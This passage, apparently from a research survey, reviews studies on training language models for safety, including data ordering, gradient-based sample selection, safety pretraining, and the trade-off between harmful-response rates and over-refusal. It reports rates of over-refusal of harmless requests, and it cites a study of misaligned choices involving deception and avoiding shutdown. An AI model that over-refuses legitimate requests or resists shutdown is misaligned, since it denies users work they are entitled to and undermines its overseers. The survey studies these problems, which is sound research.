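If $c_0 = 0.1$, the pool starts with the easiest 10% of pairs and grows to about half of all pairs a quarter of the way through training. A third curriculum divides the data into three stages of increasing difficulty. At the start of each new stage, it resets the reference model, which DPO uses to measure how far the trained model has moved. The researchers' own method combines these stages with a pool that grows within each one.

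The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three test sets. Each figure is also an average of three training runs.

| Order of safety data | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Growing pool | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Three stages | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
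| Stages and growing pool | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Easy-to-hard ordering alone lowered the average by about 4 points. This is the cleanest test of order because, like the random baseline, it uses a single stage and a fixed reference model. The larger gains could have other causes. With a growing pool, the model trains more often on easy pairs, and resetting the reference lets it move further from where it started. A run with randomly filled stages and the same resets, or a run from hard to easy, would separate these effects from the effect of difficulty.

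The combined method changed scores on two general ability tests by at most about 3 points and left over-refusal on XSTest near zero. Its advantage over random order grew with model size in single runs of Qwen3, from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion. Models that still had their original safety training gave few harmful responses, so a curriculum had few to prevent.

Kumar and colleagues also had to clean their data first. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a judge model rated 82.2% of the responses labelled "safer" as unsafe, because the label only means that a response is safer than the one it is paired with. This may help explain why safety preferences from that dataset raised Qwen 2.5 7B's attack success rate in the null-space experiments. Kumar and colleagues kept all the clean pairs and used difficulty only to order them, whereas Gupta and colleagues used it to choose which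 prompts to train on.

### Leaving out examples with large gradients

Another approach is to choose ordinary task data that does less damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed the length of each example's gradient, $G_i = \lVert \nabla L_i \rVert$. They fine-tuned three models on four tasks in sequence (general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension), using only the fifth of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median length. They used no safety data.

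These are ASRs in percent, averaged over the four stages and three training runs:

| Model | All examples | Random fifth | Middle fifth | Smallest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Training on less data explains part of the improvement. For Qwen2.5, training on a random fifth of the data reduced the attack success rate by about 21% as much as training on the middle fifth by gradient size. For LLaMA and Qwen3, it reduced the rate by nearly half as much. Compared with training on all the data, training on the middle fifth left average task accuracy almost unchanged for LLaMA and raised it by about 2 points for Qwen2.5 and 4 for Qwen3. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients made the models even safer, but accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the middle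 fifth.

By the first-order rule, if two examples conflict with safety at the same angle, the one with the longer gradient does more damage. Gradient length cannot be the whole explanation, because capping it lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues found that many examples with long gradients come from tasks with very short answers, where a chat model would normally write more. Learning to answer in a few words may also weaken the model's tendency to open with a refusal. The main tests did not measure over-refusal, and choosing the examples increased computation by 51%.

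### Safety data in pretraining

Safety data can also appear long before a model learns to chat. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the most harmful pages into conversations containing refusals, and in some runs added markers to harmful text. They introduced this material at the start of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%, and the models trained only on safe text until then. Some models never received the material and trained only on safe text throughout.

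With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models, and models that trained only on safe text were the least safe before instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. When the researchers used the markers to discard risky continuations during generation, starting at 0% worked best, probably because more practice with the markers made them more reliable.

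Models that start earlier also train on more safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains on the modified mixture for 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% trains on it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. However, holding the quantity fixed would test the effect of timing better.

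In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between two actions in scenarios involving issues such as deception and avoiding shutdown. Adding the documents as about 1% of the training data cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions from sources that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

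Much of this difference remained after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. These tests measure what a model chooses in a described scenario, so they do not show whether it would refuse a harmful request.

The documents worked almost as well when they were added only near the end of pretraining. After the same later training, the misaligned rate was 13.2% with documents throughout and 15.2% with documents only in a final stage. That stage made up 1% of the training before fine-tuning and used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Adding the documents late also reduced general ability less, with an average score of 47%, compared with 45% for documents throughout and 49% for none. Tice and colleagues could not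 afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so small gaps like these may be due to chance.

Refusal learned in pretraining does seem harder to overwrite. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled a safety-pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters into an ordinary model of the same size, with the kind of distillation that Reflection used. The student and an undistilled copy of the ordinary model then received the same safety fine-tuning, followed by training on school mathematics. The mathematics training raised the average ASR by 5.00 points in the student and 11.58 in the copy.

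The student also kept far more general ability than its teacher, averaging 48.20% on three tests compared with 27.42%. This suggests that safety pretraining reduces general ability more than Sam and colleagues found, but their comparison had no model with ordinary, unfiltered pretraining. Shang and colleagues found that the benefit depended on a safety-pretrained teacher and on training with the student's own responses. Their method also worked with larger students, including Llama-3-8B, so a developer may be able to do safety pretraining once, in a small model, and use that model to teach larger ones.

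## Is the trade-off inherent or a product of training choices?

Safety training often makes a model refuse more harmless requests or lose some of its general ability. If these side effects are inherent, a developer can only choose a balance between safety and helpfulness. If they come from training choices, a better method could reduce them without making the model less safe.

### Moving along a curve or shifting it

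Suppose a model gives every request a harm score and refuses when the score is above a threshold $t$. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0, those of harmful requests follow one with mean $d$, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The two error rates are then

$$\text{over-refusal} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{ASR} = \Phi(t - d)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$.

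| Change | $d$ | $t$ | Over-refusal (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Higher threshold | 2 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 30.9 |
| Higher threshold and better separation | 3 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Raising only the threshold moves the model along its trade-off curve, which contains all the results it can reach with $d = 2$. Separating harmful from harmless requests more clearly shifts the whole curve. A new result that is better on both measures is evidence that the curve has shifted. If the result is better on one measure and worse on the other, the model may only have moved along its old curve, and researchers need more points on that curve to tell whether it has shifted.

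The same distinction applies to safety and general ability. A method that preserves more ability but leaves the model less safe may simply have trained it less.

### The case for an inherent trade-off

Some requests are ambiguous because the same words could come from a fireworks technician or from someone planning an attack. If a model refuses such a request with probability $q$, it refuses a share $q$ of the harmless users and answers a share $1 - q$ of the harmful ones, so over-refusal and ASR on these prompts add up to 100%. If the model can only answer or refuse and has only the prompt to go on, no training can lower both. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information.

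Ambiguity explains only part of over-refusal, since models also refuse clearly harmless questions that contain alarming words. It also cannot explain why safety training lowers mathematics scores.

The main evidence for that loss in reasoning models comes from *Safety Tax*, in which Huang, Hu and colleagues fully fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a refusal and the same one-sentence thought, that the model should not answer. The other is a sample from SafeChain, in which a larger reasoning model thinks at length before responding. These are the results for s1.1-32B in percent:

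| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but also improved safety much less, which looks like a trade-off. The other two models fit this pattern less well. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 49.49% to 41.41% without making the model safer, as its ASR rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

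All the training examples were harmful prompts, with no mathematics or science to maintain reasoning. Five passes over a one-sentence thought may also have taught the model to think less about everything. The experiment therefore shows that this recipe harms reasoning, but other recipes could harm it less. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and say that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

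Some definitions of the safety tax assume that the trade-off is inherent. Wang and colleagues define the tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, and report that the remedies they reviewed still left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as any drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, so the tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves. The second definition is more useful here because it lets experiments determine whether the trade-off is inherent.

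### A trade-off that the tasks do not require

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found an unusually persistent trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, where most requests are legitimate but a careless agent could cause harm. For example, an agent asked to help free disk space should avoid deleting important files. Separate scores from 0 to 3 measure safety and helpfulness.

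Plaut used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety, on helpfulness, on both in sequence (in either order), or on the average of the two scores. Across all these versions, safer models tended to be less helpful, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Models trained on the average score fell on the same line. When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain remained.

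The training data contained almost no trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the recorded attempts at the tasks ($R^2 = 0.01$), and some attempts did well on both, for instance by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. For the combined training, the preferred attempt in each pair had to have an average of the two scores at least 2 points higher than the other attempt's. Since neither score can differ by more than 3 points, the preferred attempt had to be at least 1 point better on both.

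Each of those pairs rewarded being safer and more helpful at once, but the models did not learn to combine the two. The tasks do not force a trade-off, so the cause must lie in the models or the training method. Plaut did not test methods designed for several objectives.

### Learning rate, batch size and number of steps

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal, which is the reverse of the safety tax. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor optimisation settings cause much of this damage. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 ordinary instructions, and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and number of batches combined in each update. The best settings cut the ASR from 15.96% to 4.62%, though any response with a stock refusal phrase counted as safe. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction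 following, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

Better settings appear to have improved the trade-off, but the results are less favourable on harmless prompts that look dangerous. The next table compares ordinary settings, the best settings and a method that averages the parameters during training. A higher harmless score means a model handles these prompts better.

| Model | Ordinary, ASR | Ordinary, harmless score | Best settings, ASR | Best settings, harmless score | Averaging, ASR | Averaging, harmless score |
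|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 15.96 | 80.48 | 4.62 | 74.76 | 2.50 | 80.00 |
| Qwen 3B | 63.46 | 88.57 | 13.27 | 80.00 | 3.08 | 87.62 |
| Phi 3B | 49.04 | 82.86 | 18.27 | 77.62 | 1.54 | 78.57 |

The best settings lowered every model's harmless score by 5 to 9 points, so part of the safety gain may come from moving along the trade-off curve. Averaging is better evidence that the curve itself shifted, because it lowered the ASR further and kept the harmless scores of Llama and Qwen within a point of their values under ordinary settings. Phi's harmless score, however, fell by about 4 points.

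Kim and colleagues say that averaging works by keeping the model close to its original parameters. Their published rule is

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current model and $\bar{\theta}_t$ the average. With their best setting, $\eta = 0.25$, the original model's weight in the average falls to about one in a million after ten steps. The rule as written therefore cannot hold the model near its starting point, and the reason for the improvement remains unclear.

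Adjusting the training settings also failed to remove the damage in other experiments. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same Llama model on Alpaca with eight combinations of learning rate and batch size. The rate of highly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 15.8% with the best combination and to 46.4% with the worst. In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B lost much of its safety even at the lower of the two learning rates they used.

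### Rewarding safe output instead of refusal

The argument from ambiguity rests on the assumption that a model can only answer or refuse. The safe-completion training that OpenAI used for GPT-5 also allows partial answers. Yuan and colleagues tested it by comparing two models with a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, but one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions.

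On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when it was plainly harmless or malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, with ties in the rest. Improvement on both measures is good evidence of a shift. OpenAI had also loosened its policy to allow more general information, but the reviewers judged safety without seeing the policy, so the policy change alone cannot explain their ratings.

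Partial answers reduce the conflict over ambiguous requests but do not end it. GPT-5 gave the person asking about fireworks some safety standards and a list of things to ask suppliers, but withheld the technical values, so a real technician would still have to look elsewhere. The experiment measured helpfulness only on safety-related prompts, so it does not show whether safe completions reduce the loss of mathematical ability.

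### Training on the model's own answers

Safety data usually contains answers from people or another model. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead have a model learn from a frozen copy of itself. Their method, OPSA, resembles the distillation that Reflection used for Beam, in which a student learns from a teacher's probabilities on the student's own responses. The teacher is the frozen copy, which is given each prompt with an added instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful or answer directly if it is harmless. The student is never given the instruction, so it has to learn the behaviour itself. Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which also trains a model on its own answers but collects them in advance as fixed text. Both methods used prompts from SafeChain. All figures are percentages, and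 the ASR is averaged over three test sets.

| Model | ThinkSafe, ASR | OPSA, ASR | ThinkSafe, over-refusal | OPSA, over-refusal | Reasoning before | ThinkSafe, reasoning | OPSA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.02 | 15.42 | 14.76 | 6.41 | 51.72 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.84 | 3.92 | 4.61 | 11.86 | 71.42 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.12 | 1.92 | 8.13 | 6.17 | 84.04 | 83.31 | 86.58 |
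| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.02 | 32.33 | 13.89 | 6.30 | 61.23 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.02 | 8.76 | 7.97 | 4.05 | 73.00 | 71.06 | 71.76 |

OPSA gave a lower ASR and less over-refusal than ThinkSafe for Qwen3-0.6B and the two R1-Distill models, so it shifted the trade-off curve for them. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ASR fell by 9.92 points but over-refusal rose by 7.25, so OPSA may only have moved this model along the curve. OPSA preserved more reasoning ability than ThinkSafe in all five models, and two of them scored higher on reasoning than before safety training.

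Fu and colleagues also report a single safety score that averages three ASRs and two over-refusal rates, giving 60% of the weight to ASR. For Qwen3-1.7B, the change in this score is

$$0.6 \times 9.92 - 0.4 \times 7.25 \approx 3.05$$

The score can therefore rise when a model just moves along its curve.

This weakens their tests of data size and composition, which use only the combined score. OPSA beat ThinkSafe at all five data sizes they tried, from 10% of the data to all of it. Its average lead was 7.6 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 6.6 for Qwen3-0.6B. They then trained both models on each combination of 8, 16, 24, 48, 96 or 128 harmful prompts with 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as many harmless ones. OPSA scored higher in all 24 combinations for Qwen3-0.6B and in 22 for R1-Distill-1.5B.

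The advantage does not depend on one particular dataset size, but the balance between refusing and answering depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A related experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. The combined score had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points across these mixtures, but refusal of one set of harmless prompts averaged 23.5%, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points.

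The instruction given to the teacher also changes the balance. Fu and colleagues recommend the instruction that most often turns the teacher's unsafe answers into safe ones. They report no matching increase in over-refusal, but their detailed results show one. For Qwen3-1.7B, going from the weakest instruction to the strongest cut the ASR on HarmBench from 41.9% to 9.3% but raised refusal of harmless prompts on one test from 0.0% to 19.0%.

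OPSA differs from ThinkSafe both in using fresh responses and in matching probabilities, so comparing the two methods does not separate the effects of these differences. Shang and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh responses by keeping the same safety-pretrained teacher but training the student on the teacher's responses instead of its own. The student could then end up less robust than after ordinary safety fine-tuning.

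### Rewriting safety data in the model's own style

Huang and colleagues noticed that training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of one of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only 1 point. A larger model from the same family had written the SafeChain answers, so they suggested that familiar data might do less damage. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea by having a model rewrite the reasoning and answers in existing safety data in its own words. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the task, they used the original text instead.

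The model s1.1-7B was trained on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets. Before safety training, its average reasoning score was 57.8% and its average attack success rate (ASR) was 61.7%.

| Safety data | Original, reasoning | Original, ASR | Rewritten, reasoning | Rewritten, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 0.5 | 48.7 | 3.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 1.6 | 44.1 | 1.9 |
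| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 1.6 | 42.3 | 1.6 |

The shift is clearest with R1-ACT, where reasoning doubled while the ASR stayed the same. With DirectRefusal, the model recovered 30.2 points of reasoning, but its ASR rose by 3.2 points. A 32-billion-parameter version showed a similar pattern with DirectRefusal, as rewriting raised reasoning from 47.0% to 60.1% and the ASR from 3.0% to 6.1%.

Some of the original damage may come from using too much data. Ten DirectRefusal examples cut the ASR from 61.7% to 10.7%, and ten from STAR-1 cut it to 1.8%. As Xie and colleagues increased the original DirectRefusal data from 100 examples, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. But even after training on only ten STAR-1 examples, the model over-refused, rejecting about 70% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The main comparison of original and rewritten data does not include over-refusal, so it covers only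 the trade-off between safety and reasoning.

Xie and colleagues also argue that a model's reasoning gets worse as its output moves away from its original style. They measured this by comparing its answers to mathematics problems before and after training. A model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers anyway, so the correlation is weak evidence that the change in style causes the decline. A more convincing experiment kept the number of safety examples at 600 and raised the share that had been rewritten from 0% to 100%, which increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%.

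### How unfamiliar wording can look like gradient conflict

The loss on a written answer is a sum over its tokens. Some tokens determine whether the model refuses, while others only affect tone, length or format. The safety gradient therefore has a part from the decision and a part from the wording, and so does its dot product with the helpfulness gradient:

$$g_h \cdot g_s = g_h \cdot g_{\text{decision}} + g_h \cdot g_{\text{wording}}$$

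In the earlier example of gradient surgery, the helpfulness gradient was (3, 1) and the safety gradient was (−1, 1), with a dot product of −2. Suppose the safety gradient is the sum of (0, 1) from the decision to refuse and (−1, 0) from the wording of the refusal. The dot product with the helpfulness gradient is 1 for the decision and −3 for the wording. Learning to refuse would then slightly improve helpfulness, and all the conflict would come from the wording. A single cosine for the whole answer combines the two effects, so it can't show that only the wording conflicts with helpfulness.

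Familiar answers reduce the wording part. If the answers in the data follow a distribution $q$ and the model's own answers follow $p_\theta$, the average gradient of the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\bigl[-\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

This is zero when $q$ and $p_\theta$ are the same, because the model has nothing to learn from the data. Otherwise, training pushes the model towards $q$ in every way that the two differ. Data from another model therefore teaches that model's style as well as its refusals. When the model being trained writes the refusals itself, its usual style changes less and more of the gradient concerns the decision whether to refuse.

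Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of self-distillation in *EOPSA* and found that an instruction to refuse can still change the style of a response. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student. Of those tokens, 71.0% were unrelated to safety, such as punctuation or common words, and they accounted for 51.7% of the group's divergence. Training only on the safety-relevant tokens, about 2% of the total, made models safer and preserved more reasoning than training on every token. The study measured divergence, not gradients, so the share of gradient conflict that comes from wording is still unknown.

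*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports a related problem in vision-language models, which gave shorter answers, relied on stock refusals and attended less to the image after self-distillation for safety. The paper attributes this to how the safety instructions changed the teacher's responses. A safety tax can therefore occur even when a model is its own teacher.

Rewriting the safety data did not remove all of the loss in reasoning in Xie and colleagues' main experiment. After training on rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B still scored 9.1 points lower on reasoning than it had before. The remaining loss could come from wording that was still unfamiliar to the model, or from the kind of overlap between safety and ability that Young's geometric theory describes.

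In another run, they trained the same model on the rewritten data with QLoRA, a low-memory form of LoRA, and a lower learning rate. It scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly more than before safety training, and its ASR fell from 61.7% to 1.3%. The matching run on the original data has exactly the same ASR as the untrained model, which suggests an error, so the benefit of rewriting in this setting is uncertain. But the run on the rewritten data shows that this model could become much safer on these tests without getting worse at reasoning.
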